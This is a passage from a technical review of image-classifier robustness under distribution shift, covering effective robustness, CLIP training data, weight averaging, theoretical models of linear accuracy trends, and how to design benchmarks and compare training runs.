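Adding LAION images raised the shifted average by about 10 points under both methods, while ImageNet accuracy rose by only one point. The YFCC images raised the shifted average by about 3 to 4 points, and part of the contrastive network's gain came from its higher ImageNet accuracy. So here too, the images mattered more than the training method. Feuer and colleagues also report that accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch depended strongly on the training data, while accuracy on ImageNet-V2 seemed to depend more on architecture.

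### Different sources for different shifts

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested whether some kinds of training images help on every distribution shift and others on none. They trained CLIP-style networks with a ResNet-50 on six sources of captioned images, varying the number of images and the length of training to get a trend line for each source. They then compared the lines on each of the four test sets.

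| Source | Content | Pairs | Where it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr images with their captions | 15 million | |
| LAION | images from web pages | 15 million | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | images from web pages | 12 million | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | mostly photographs from 350 Reddit forums | 12 million | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | images from a stock library | 15 million | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
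| WIT | images from Wikipedia | 5 million | |

On ImageNet-V2, models trained on all six sources follow the same line. On the other test sets no source is consistently best, and Wikipedia's careful curation brought no consistent advantage over sources with little filtering. RedCaps gives the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, a test set of household objects, which fits its content, since its makers chose forums that post mainly photographs. Shutterstock is best on ImageNet-Sketch and among the best on ImageNet-R, as one would expect of test sets that share pictures.

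Combining two data sources diluted the robustness of the better one in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. They trained on a mixture of 7.5 million image-text pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and the resulting line lay between the lines for 15 million pairs from either source alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as the smaller mixture. When they varied the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two networks, each trained on one source, gave results on the same line as training a single network on the mixture. Adding a source that helps on one shift can therefore reduce accuracy on another.

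These networks are weak, so the pattern may not hold for strong ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that it does, because the developers of an open copy of CLIP found that their networks trained on 15 million pairs or fewer lie on the same trend as OpenAI's, which were trained on 400 million. Feuer and colleagues are more sceptical because they found that a trend among weak networks may not extend to strong ones when the training loss changes. The two positions are compatible, since Nguyen and colleagues kept the loss fixed.

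### Which test set is the familiar one

All these comparisons measure robustness relative to ImageNet accuracy, even for networks that never trained on ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the result can depend on this choice. They made a second familiar test set from YFCC images held out of training, using the images' tags as class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, YFCC-trained networks mostly do better on ImageNet-V2 than ImageNet-trained ones, but at a given YFCC accuracy they mostly do worse.

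A network trained on YFCC has low ImageNet accuracy for its quality because ImageNet photographs differ slightly from its training data. The baseline trend therefore predicts too low an accuracy for it on ImageNet-V2, and the network exceeds the prediction. The same artifact puts an ImageNet-trained network above the trend when accuracy on YFCC is the reference.

Shi and colleagues instead predict the shifted accuracy from both familiar accuracies. With x for accuracy on ImageNet and y for accuracy on the other source, both on the logit scale, their baseline is

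predicted shifted accuracy (logit) = w₁x + w₂y + b

The constants w₁, w₂ and b come from a single fit to all the networks, including some trained on mixtures of the two sources. Effective robustness is again the actual accuracy minus the prediction. The table gives average effective robustness in percentage points, first with ImageNet as the only familiar set and then with two familiar sets. Because the fit includes every network, those trained only on ImageNet can lie below the baseline.

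| Training data | Familiar sets | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (compared with YFCC) | ImageNet | −1.2 | −2.8 | −1.3 | −1.0 |
| YFCC | ImageNet | +1.7 | +3.4 | +1.9 | +3.3 |
| YFCC | ImageNet and YFCC | −0.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| ImageNet (compared with LAION) | ImageNet | −1.2 | −9.5 | −7.6 | −1.9 |
| LAION | ImageNet | +1.4 | +9.5 | +8.7 | +4.2 |
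| LAION | ImageNet and LAION | 0.0 | −0.7 | −1.1 | +1.8 |

In the comparison that uses one familiar set, the caption-trained LAION networks beat the ImageNet-trained ones on all four shifts, by about 19 points on renditions, 16 on sketches, 6 on ObjectNet and under 3 on ImageNet-V2. With two familiar sets, this lead almost disappears. In the one-set comparison, networks trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION fall between the two pure groups on every shift, which agrees with the dilution that Nguyen and colleagues found.

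The claim that CLIP-type networks gain on every shift at once still holds for accuracy, because a new baseline doesn't change how many sketches a network labels correctly. At equal ImageNet accuracy, the LAION-trained networks were on average better on all four sets. However, the study undermines the further inference that these networks are generally robust to distribution shift.

The second baseline cannot show whether training on LAION makes networks more robust in general. If it did, those networks would also do well on held-out LAION images, and the fit would attribute their whole advantage to LAION accuracy. Effective robustness near zero is therefore consistent with two explanations: LAION contains pictures like the test sets, or it teaches something broader. Some networks that Shi and colleagues left out of the fit provide a partial check. For vision transformers trained on 400 million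 LAION pairs, switching to the second baseline lowers effective robustness from 39.8 points to 7.5 on ImageNet-R and from 38.9 to −1.3 on sketches, so the fit also works for much stronger networks. But the fit included other LAION-trained networks, so both explanations remain possible.

The fits are more useful for a different purpose, which is to see what happens to the trend between two shifts when the training data vary. Across the 107 networks in the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone gives an R² of 0.99 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.85 for ObjectNet, but only 0.22 for ImageNet-R and 0.28 for sketches. Adding LAION accuracy raises the last two to 0.98 and 0.94. Let a be accuracy on sketches and b accuracy on ImageNet-V2, on the logit scale:

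a = m₁x + n₁y + c₁

b = m₂x + n₂y + c₂

If n₁ and n₂ are zero, a and b depend on x alone, so a determines b, as in the surveys of published models. Otherwise a fixes only the sum m₁x + n₁y, and two networks with the same sketch score can have different scores on ImageNet-V2 unless n₁/m₁ = n₂/m₂. For example, one network may have reached its sketch score by being strong in general and the other by training on LAION.

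A baseline that uses accuracy on one familiar test set is still useful, because adding a second set can change how networks with the same training data rank. Shi and colleagues ranked the LAION-trained networks by effective robustness twice, first using LAION accuracy alone as the baseline and then using both LAION and ImageNet accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.65 on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet but −0.49 on ImageNet-V2. They therefore recommend their two-set baseline mainly for comparing networks with different training data. It also requires knowing the training data, which rules out many commercial models.

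### Fine-tuning and averaging weights

Most people who use a pretrained network fine-tune it on their own task. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raises ImageNet accuracy but shrinks the network's advantage under shift. According to Fang and colleagues' summary, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) found that effective robustness falls almost continuously during fine-tuning. Stopping early therefore preserves some of it, and *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues) lists partial fine-tuning among the few known ways to get a network above the trend.

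Another way, which Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2022, is to take a weighted average of each weight's values before and after fine-tuning. This gives a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. Shi and colleagues tested both procedures on networks they had pretrained on YFCC or LAION. They fine-tuned on ImageNet for 50,000 steps and weighted the two networks equally when averaging. The table gives average effective robustness with ImageNet as the familiar set, using the same baselines as before.

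| Pretraining and procedure | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC, fine-tuned | +0.2 | −2.9 | +2.2 | −3.4 |
| YFCC, averaged | +2.0 | +3.6 | +5.5 | +2.1 |
| LAION, fine-tuned | −0.1 | −4.5 | +3.5 | −4.1 |
| LAION, averaged | +1.7 | +13.1 | +16.8 | +1.5 |

Fine-tuning removed the advantage on ObjectNet but only part of it on sketches. On ObjectNet, the fine-tuned networks fell to about 2 points below those trained only on ImageNet, a gap well within the spread among the ImageNet-only networks. On ImageNet-R, the networks pretrained on YFCC kept no advantage, while those pretrained on LAION kept about 5 points. On sketches, the YFCC networks kept about 3 points and the LAION networks about 11.

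Averaging raised effective robustness on all four sets, which few other single changes do. Compared with plain fine-tuning, the LAION networks gained 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2, 17.5 on ImageNet-R, 13.4 on sketches and 5.6 on ObjectNet. The YFCC networks gained 1.8, 6.5, 3.3 and 5.5 on the same sets. The gains on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet are almost the same for both sources, but the gains on ImageNet-R and sketches are much larger for LAION. This pattern would be expected if averaging restores whatever pretraining supplied.

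When accuracy is predicted from two familiar test sets, the averaged LAION networks still exceed the prediction by 7.4 points on ImageNet-R and 10.2 on sketches, but by only 0.8 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.3 on ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from these remaining gains, because it is unclear exactly what counts as an averaged network's training data. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 33 networks made by averaging CLIP models from before and after fine-tuning. They gradually replaced the strength of the patterns in one image with that of another, keeping the positions of the edges, and recorded how the networks' answers changed. Sensitivity to this change accounts for the averaged networks' robustness much better than ImageNet accuracy does. Across their wider set of models and shifts, however, no single measure was consistently the best predictor.

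## Theoretical accounts of when shifted accuracies move together

Published models and repeated runs give different answers because their accuracies vary for different reasons. Imagine a large pool of networks with many runs of each recipe, and let A and B be a network's true accuracies on two shifted sets. The covariance of A and B across the pool splits exactly into two parts:

cov(A, B) = cov(Ā, B̄) + average of cov(A, B | recipe)

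Here Ā and B̄ are a recipe's average accuracies over all its runs. The first part measures whether recipes that do well on one set also do well on the other. The second measures whether runs that beat their recipe's average on one set also beat it on the other. Each variance splits the same way. The first part dominates in a collection of published models and is zero in Jordan's experiment, which has only one recipe.

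ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet make a good example. Take the run-to-run standard deviations that Jordan estimated, 0.257 points for sketches and 0.179 for ObjectNet, and suppose that these deviations are uncorrelated within every recipe. The figures for the recipes are invented: their average accuracies correlate at 0.95 and have the same standard deviation, S, on both sets. The overall correlation is then

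r = 0.95·S² / √((S² + 0.257²)(S² + 0.179²))

| Spread between recipes, S (points, invented) | Overall r | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

When recipes are 8 points apart, variation between runs of the same recipe hardly affects the correlation. If the runs' deviations were perfectly correlated, r would be 0.950, and if they were perfectly opposed, it would be 0.949. A survey of varied models therefore can't show whether a run that beats its recipe's average on sketches also does so on household objects. Comparing recipes, in turn, takes more than repeated runs of one recipe, even a thousand of them. Networks whose average accuracies differ by a few tenths of a point fall between these two cases, and sampling noise from a finite test set further lowers their measured correlation.

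A theory still has to explain why the averages of different training recipes lie so close to a line, and why the deviations of single runs mostly don't.

### A random shift in many dimensions

Older theory bounds the difference between a network's accuracies on two distributions by some measure of the distance between the distributions. Such a bound allows a range of accuracies, so it predicts shifted accuracy precisely only when the two accuracies are nearly equal. In experiments, however, different networks' accuracies on the two distributions fall close to a line even when the networks lose tens of percentage points under the shift. Miller and colleagues therefore built a toy model in which the accuracies fall on a line without being nearly equal.

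The model has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ and σ with γσ, where α, β and γ are fixed positive numbers and Δ is a random direction. Each classifier is linear, with weights θ, and predicts the sign of θ·x.

Projecting a Gaussian cloud onto θ gives an ordinary bell curve, so a classifier's accuracy is the area under that curve on the correct side of zero. Write Φ(z) for the area to the left of z under the standard bell curve. Then

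accuracy = Φ(z), with z = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)

shifted accuracy = Φ( (α/γ)·z + (β/γσ)·c ), with c = θ·Δ / ‖θ‖

The probit transform inverts Φ, so the probit of the shifted accuracy is α/γ times the probit of the ordinary accuracy, plus a deviation that depends on c, the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. The logit transform works nearly as well because its curve has almost the same shape as the probit curve.

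A random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it. The typical size of c is 1/√d, or about 0.003 in the 100,000 dimensions that Miller and colleagues simulated. Their theorem says that with probability at least 1 − p,

|c| ≤ √(2·log(2/p) / d)

For the bound to hold for 1,000 classifiers at once, 2/p becomes 2,000/p. With d = 100,000, the bound at 95% probability is still only 0.015, so with that probability all of them lie near one line. In the simulation, α/γ was 0.7, so a classifier with 80% ordinary accuracy should get about 72% under the shift, and one with 95% should get about 87.5%. Nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

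The proof requires Δ to be independent of the classifiers. To break the linear trend, Miller and colleagues directed the shift against one trained classifier, with c = −0.03. That shift is still almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights, but c is about ten times as large in magnitude as expected by chance, and the targeted classifier fell far below the trend. Training on 50 or 100 examples from a third source that resembled the shifted data put classifiers above the trend by raising shifted accuracy and lowering ordinary accuracy, much as pretraining on web images can put a network above the ImageNet trend.

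The model also fails if the cloud is wider in some directions than in others and the shift adds equal noise in all of them. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records the cloud's spread in each direction, and let τ² be the variance of the added noise. The ratio of ordinary to shifted accuracy on the probit scale, squared, is then

1 + τ²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ)

This ratio differs between classifiers because those that rely on directions with little natural variation lose the most accuracy under the noise. Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, so random pixel noise should weaken the linear trend, and noise with the same covariance as the images should restore it. The CIFAR-10 test described earlier, in which R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, agrees with this prediction. It is the best evidence for the model from real images, but it covers only one artificial shift. The theory does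 not provide a way to predict whether a natural shift, such as the move from photographs to sketches, behaves like a random direction.

The theorem covers one shift at a time, but the same algebra extends to two. With separate random directions for shifts A and B, and k for the factor β/γσ of each shift,

z_A = m_A·z + k_A·c_A

z_B = m_B·z + k_B·c_B

Among varied models, z ranges widely, so z_A and z_B rise together. Among runs of one recipe, z is almost constant, and only c_A and c_B vary. If training scatters the runs' weights equally in all directions, the correlation between c_A and c_B is the cosine of the angle between the two shifts. This cosine is about zero for unrelated shifts and larger for related ones, such as sketches and renditions. One simple model can therefore produce both patterns found in experiments, although this extension assumes that the two shifts are independent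 and does not explain why.

### Models that make similar errors

The Gaussian model makes strong assumptions about the data. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that image classifiers tend to fail on the same images, and make no assumptions about the shape of the data. Their first assumption is that a stronger model rarely misclassifies an image that a weaker one gets right. For 66 ImageNet models from the study by Recht and colleagues, they computed how often the weaker model of a pair was right and the stronger one wrong. This happened on fewer than 9% of images for every pair and fewer than 5% for 76% of pairs. If two models with accuracies of 60% and 80% made independent errors, it would happen on 12% of images.

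The second assumption limits the shift. For any three models, each image fits one of eight patterns, depending on which of the models classify it correctly. The share of images with each pattern must not change too much from the ordinary test set to the shifted one, except for the two patterns in which all three models are right or all three are wrong. Mania and Sra ignore those two because a change in their shares moves all three points up or down by the same amount.

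To see why the two assumptions together produce a line, suppose the ordering is perfect, so that a stronger model gets right every image that a weaker one does. Suppose also that three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on the original set. Then 10% of the images are ones that only the second and third models get right, and another 10% are ones that only the third gets right. On the shifted set, each group makes up a new share of the images, and the slope from one model to the next is the new share divided by the old one. If neither share changes much in proportion, the two slopes are similar and the three points lie near a line.

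Mania and Sra measured how often each of the 274,560 patterns of right and wrong answers across three of the 66 models occurred. Each pattern's share of images on ImageNet-V2 was between 0.69 times its original share minus 0.5 points and 1.38 times its original share plus 0.8 points. If a weaker model is never right on an image that a stronger one gets wrong, these limits guarantee that the middle model of the three is at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. A line placed between the points halves the largest distance, to about 2.7 points. This bound rises to 4.2 points if the weaker model can be right where the stronger one is wrong on up to 5% of images.

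Neither perfectly ordered models nor a mild shift is enough alone to make accuracies move together. In one constructed example, perfectly ordered models go from accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% to 50%, 90% and 90% under an extreme shift. In another, models with independent errors have accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6% after a shift as mild as ImageNet-V2.

A guarantee of about 4 points is loose, because the models are at most 1 point from a straight line on the probit scale, compared with up to 4.4 points in plain percentages. Mania and Sra suggest that the good probit fit may be a coincidence, because the curve runs close to their worst-case bound. A line in two pieces fits the same data almost equally well, with an R² of 0.997 against 0.998 for the probit line. Their account therefore explains why the points lie near some smooth rising curve, but not why that curve is so close to a probit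 line.

The account also treats one pair of distributions at a time. Its first assumption concerns only the ordinary images and needs one check, but its second needs a separate check for each shifted set. If the second holds for two shifted sets, accuracy on each follows ordinary accuracy, so the two follow each other. Mania and Sra checked ImageNet-V2 and a repeat of CIFAR-10, both mild shifts, and even for the CIFAR-10 repeat the guarantee was poor if the same limit had to cover the rarest patterns. Harder shifts would strain the second assumption. The invented trend sketched in the first section divides the odds by six, which takes accuracies of 60%, 80% and 90% to 20%, 40% and 60%. The slope is 1 between the first two models and 2 between the last two, and the middle model is 6.7 points below the line through the others.

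The argument hardly applies to runs of one recipe. The variance figures from Jordan's experiment imply that, for two of his ResNet-18 runs, each is right and the other wrong on about 6.4% of the ImageNet images, while their accuracies typically differ by only about 0.1 percentage points. Neither run dominates the other, so their similar errors give no reason to expect the slightly better one to be more accurate under a shift.

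Why models make similar errors remains unexplained. Mania and Sra ask whether the cause is training data or model type, and guess that CLIP, which was well above the ImageNet-V2 trend, makes different errors from earlier networks.

### Directions missing from the training data

A theory of single runs has to say what the training data leave undetermined. Cohen-Wang and colleagues work this out for logistic regression, a linear classifier that has a list of weights w and reduces the loss

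L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y·w·x))

summed over the training examples. They assume that the training inputs all lie in a subspace W, a flat slice of the full space, so that some directions never vary in training. They also assume that the loss has a minimum, which excludes data that the classifier could separate perfectly, since the weights would then grow forever. The argument has four steps.

1. Each training example changes the weights by some multiple of x itself. Since every x lies in W, gradient descent moves the weights only within W.
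2. The part of the weights perpendicular to W therefore keeps its starting value throughout training.
3. Within W the loss is strictly convex, a bowl with a single lowest point w*. With a suitable learning rate, training reaches that point from any start.
4. The final weights are w* plus the perpendicular part of the starting weights.

All runs produce the same prediction for an input inside W because the perpendicular part contributes nothing, but the starting weights affect the prediction when the input has a component outside W.

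Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of an image's shape and colour scores, and the colour score is 0 in every training image. Two runs both learn a shape weight of 1.5, but their colour weights stay at their initial values of +0.3 and −0.3. Both runs output 0.45 for an image with a shape score of 0.3 and a colour score of 0. If the colour score is 2 instead, the first run outputs 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05 and the second outputs 0.45 − 0.6 = −0.15, so they disagree about the image's class.

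Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this to explain pretraining, which supplies better starting weights. It should help on an out-of-support shift, whose images are of a kind missing from the training data, and not on an in-support shift, which only changes how often familiar kinds of image appear. They tested this by making two shifts of each type from ImageNet:

| Shift | Type | Training images | Test images |
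|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | in-support | half have a colour tint that matches their class, half a random tint | random tint |
| Class frequencies | in-support | 500 classes are rare | the same 500 are common |
| New tint | out-of-support | no tint | random tint |
| Flip | out-of-support | upright | upside down |

A vision transformer trained from scratch provided the baseline trend, and two pretrained networks of the same architecture were fine-tuned in several ways. The pretrained networks had effective robustness close to zero on both in-support shifts but substantial on both out-of-support shifts. The strength of the bias hardly mattered, except when 90% of the training images had the misleading tint. Pretraining then helped somewhat, perhaps because images with a random tint were so rare in training that they were nearly out-of-support. Fine-tuning with a very low learning rate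 also kept some robustness on the misleading tint, but those networks were less accurate overall.

Natural shifts don't come with such labels, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet photographs from shifted images and counted an image as in-support if it was at least a fifth as likely under ImageNet as under the shift. Only 162 sketches counted as in-support, too few to measure any one network precisely. Of the 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images, 8,080 counted as out-of-support, yet pretraining helped very little on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that these photographs look like ImageNet's, so unfamiliarity is probably not why networks fail on them. That is plausible, but it means that the classifier's split alone does not predict where pretraining helps.

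A further test on satellite photographs compared pretraining with retraining the last layer on data balanced across world regions. Each method made the networks more robust, but the two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, and using both corrected most of the errors that either corrected alone. This fits the view that robustness has separate parts.

The theory implies a result for pairs of shifts that Cohen-Wang and colleagues do not test. If sketches and odd poses extend outside W in perpendicular directions, and a run's starting weights in those directions are independent, its luck on one shift does not predict its luck on the other. If two shifts share a direction outside W, a run's luck on them should be correlated. Jordan's results fit this pattern, as does the run-to-run spread, which is much larger on the three harder sets than on ImageNet.

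Other results from repeated runs do not fit the theory well when it is taken literally. Logistic regression gives every run the same answer on familiar images, but Jordan's networks with different seeds disagreed on about 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The order of the training images would not matter in logistic regression either, whereas in Jordan's networks the starting weights had no special role among the seed's random choices. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would also gradually erase the starting values on which the argument depends. The BiT runs of D'Amour and colleagues, which all started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer, varied more on ObjectNet than ResNet-50s trained from scratch did. The runs support the broad claim that training leaves behaviour on unfamiliar images less determined, but not the claim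 that frozen starting weights are the mechanism. A direct test would compare the spread between runs on in-support and out-of-support images of equal difficulty.

### When the lines fail or reverse

All three accounts hold only if the shift affects the useful features alike. The line can slope downward if some feature helps on ordinary images but misleads on shifted ones. In a two-class example with invented numbers, an object's shape gives the right answer for 80% of images on every test set, while the background does so for 90% of ordinary images. Set A swaps the backgrounds, so they are right 10% of the time, and set B assigns them at random. Networks differ in how often they follow the background.

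| Share decided by background | Ordinary accuracy | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Accuracy on both shifted sets falls as ordinary accuracy rises, but the two shifted accuracies move together perfectly because the same misleading cue determines both. On a third set whose backgrounds resembled the training images, accuracy would rise with ordinary accuracy and so fall as accuracy on the first two sets rises. Whether two shifted accuracies move together depends on whether the two shifts change the same cue in the same direction.

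Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove a version of this for linear regression. In their setup, some features have the same relation to the target in every environment, and others are copies of the target plus noise whose size depends on the environment. Adding a noisy copy to the model always reduces in-distribution error, but it increases error under shift if the noise changes enough.

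They looked for the effect in Camelyon17, the tumour dataset on which Miller and colleagues had found no clear linear trend. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different seeds and froze all but the last layer. They then retrained that layer with ten new seeds for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within most of the ten groups, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the hospitals seen in training and lowered it on the new one.

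Ordinary accuracy varied little, so Teney and colleagues also trained 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushes them to rely on different features. Among these classifiers, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the familiar hospitals and then fell. When they plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes over the training data, with all ten groups together, the fall disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Differences between the groups had hidden the trend within them, just as differences between training recipes hide the pattern across runs.

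Teney and colleagues also found reversals on four of five other datasets by recording accuracy after every training epoch, using standard networks without the penalty. The evidence that lines can reverse is therefore good, but it doesn't show how often they do. The clearest Camelyon17 pattern comes from last layers deliberately made to differ, and not every group shows it. Teney and colleagues propose that the pattern depends on the size of the shift, with mild shifts such as ImageNet-V2 producing a rising line and extreme shifts producing uniformly low accuracy, but they call this ordering informal.

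Errors in the training labels can also make ordinary and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers that fit mislabelled examples in data with many features irrelevant to the task. To fit a wrong label, a classifier has to put weight on something that distinguishes that example, and irrelevant features can do this. The weight may barely reduce accuracy on ordinary images, where those features vary little, but reduce it a lot when a shift changes them. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the shifted error of a linear classifier under such conditions, and report negative correlations on both synthetic and real data. Larger training sets did not remove the negative correlation.

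Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that if a test set can reveal that a network relies on a misleading cue, networks that rely on it more should have higher ordinary accuracy and lower shifted accuracy. The test set cannot then show a strong positive linear correlation between the two accuracies. Most widely used benchmarks do show one, so Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for judging methods meant to remove misleading cues.

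By this standard, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet are poor tests of reliance on misleading cues. But accuracies could also fall close to a line because all the networks rely on a cue to a similar degree. This seems to be true of ObjectNet, whose unusual backgrounds and poses greatly reduce networks' accuracy, while standard models stay close to its trend line. Such a test set can reveal a weakness that every network has, but it is of little use for finding which network has it least.

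## Choosing test sets, training runs and scores

Researchers who propose a new classifier or training method usually test it on several shifted sets and draw one conclusion about its robustness, but they group the sets differently. *CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) averages ImageNet-V2 with four other shifted sets. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) groups ImageNet-V2 with the ImageNet validation set as familiar data and treats ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and a synthetic set as the shifts.

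The surveys of published models support the grouping that Elisha and colleagues use, because a model's ImageNet-V2 score adds little to its ordinary ImageNet score. Elisha and colleagues fine-tune vision transformers on 1,500 images so that the regions driving a prediction match parts of the object, such as a bird's beak and wings. They report better robustness on all five shifts, but ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch share drawings, so the five results are not fully independent.

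### What an average hides

CLIMP is a CLIP-style network that replaces the usual transformers with Mamba, which reads its input in sequence and keeps a running memory. Shabtay and colleagues trained it and several transformer-based models on the same 12 million captioned images. The table compares one of their two CLIMP versions with RoPE-ViT, the transformer-based model with the best average. The last column divides each difference by five to give its contribution to the gap between the averages.

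| Test set | CLIMP (Mamba-2) | RoPE-ViT | Difference | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 37.0% | 34.4% | +2.6 | +0.52 |
| ImageNet-R | 46.6% | 47.8% | −1.2 | −0.24 |
| ImageNet-A | 15.6% | 16.3% | −0.7 | −0.14 |
| ImageNet-O, a companion to ImageNet-A | 49.8% | 40.1% | +9.7 | +1.94 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.0% | 27.4% | −0.4 | −0.08 |
| Average | 35.2% | 33.2% | +2.0 | |

Shabtay and colleagues print 34.8% for the CLIMP average, but their five figures average 35.2%. Nearly all of CLIMP's lead over RoPE-ViT comes from ImageNet-O, and it shrinks to 0.1 points without that set. RoPE-ViT scores higher on three of the five sets. CLIMP's lead on ImageNet-V2 suggests that it also classifies ordinary photographs better, in which case the usual trend would predict higher scores on renditions and sketches too. It scores lower on both, so it probably has less effective robustness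 than RoPE-ViT on those two sets.

Giving test sets equal weights in an average doesn't give them equal influence. Models with the same ImageNet accuracy differ far less on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet-R, so ImageNet-V2 hardly affects their order. Overlap between sets also adds to the imbalance. If a third of ImageNet-R is sketches copied from ImageNet-Sketch, an average over five sets that include both gives sketches a weight of 1/5 + 1/15, or about 27%.

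An average can also cancel real differences. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, compared two ways of using a pretrained vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes. One is fine-tuning. The other is attention transfer, which trains a new network from random weights to copy the pretrained network's attention maps. These maps record how strongly the pretrained network relates each part of an image to every other part. Ponnock's score is shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, averaged over four test sets. The table gives the fine-tuned network's lead in this score, in points, after both networks completed their training schedules.

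| Seed | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-V2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.49 | −0.45 | −0.42 | +0.12 | +0.44 |
| 1 | +3.80 | −2.18 | −1.71 | +0.59 | +0.13 |
| 2 | +2.96 | −0.07 | +0.31 | +1.20 | +1.10 |

Fine-tuning beats attention transfer by about 3 points on ImageNet-A with every seed, but attention transfer makes up part of the loss on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so the two methods look about equally robust on average. Attention transfer's leads on those two sets are nearly equal for each seed, as expected, since the sets share images, but there are only three pairs.

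### Benchmarks that disagree

Averaging makes most sense when the sets measure the same thing. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, checked whether this was true of benchmarks built around a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, one such benchmark, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, so a network can learn the background instead of the bird. The usual score is accuracy on the group where the network does worst, for example water birds on land.

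Bell and colleagues correlated the published scores of methods meant to stop networks from using such cues. Scores on Waterbirds correlated negatively with scores on NICO++, which varies the backgrounds of many kinds of object. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. The scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points on each benchmark, so the disagreement isn't due to the methods all scoring about the same. Some of it may be noise, because a different method came first on Waterbirds when Bell and colleagues ran their own evaluation.

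They propose three conditions for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and the benchmark must agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty. To measure that difficulty they train one network normally and another with extra weight on small groups, then calculate

K = log [ P(worst-group labels | reweighted network) / P(worst-group labels | ordinary network) ]

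A large K means the misleading cue is a main reason ordinary training fails. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so NICO++ hardly tests reliance on the cue. A set of ImageNet pictures with varied backgrounds failed all three conditions.

Bell and colleagues advise engineers to calculate K for their own data and use the method that performs best on the benchmark with the closest K. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new problem. The method chosen this way beat the one with the best average over all benchmarks on six datasets, by 0.2 to 2.2 points, and lost on the other two, by 0.9 and 3.6. This is modest support, and their benchmarks don't include ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch or ObjectNet. The reasoning still applies to those four. For example, a team whose users photograph objects at home learns more from ObjectNet than from an average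 in which drawings count for a quarter.

### How many runs a comparison needs

CLIMP trails RoPE-ViT by 0.4 points on sketches, and Shabtay and colleagues report one accuracy for each model. In Jordan's 1,000 runs, true accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch had a standard deviation of 0.257 points between runs of one recipe. The difference in accuracy between two independent runs has twice the variance, so its standard deviation is 0.257 × √2, or about 0.36 points.

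Suppose a new training method scores 0.5 points higher on sketches than the old one, with one run of each. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about one time in six. Accounting for the random choice of test images raises the standard deviation of a single score to about 0.29 points and the chance of such a gap to about one in five.

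More runs shrink the noise. With n runs of each recipe, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain g at the usual 5% threshold,

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / g² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / g²

| True gain on sketches | Runs of each recipe, σ = 0.257 | Runs of each recipe, σ = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
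| 1 point | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 points | 5 | 6 |
| 0.25 points | 17 | 22 |

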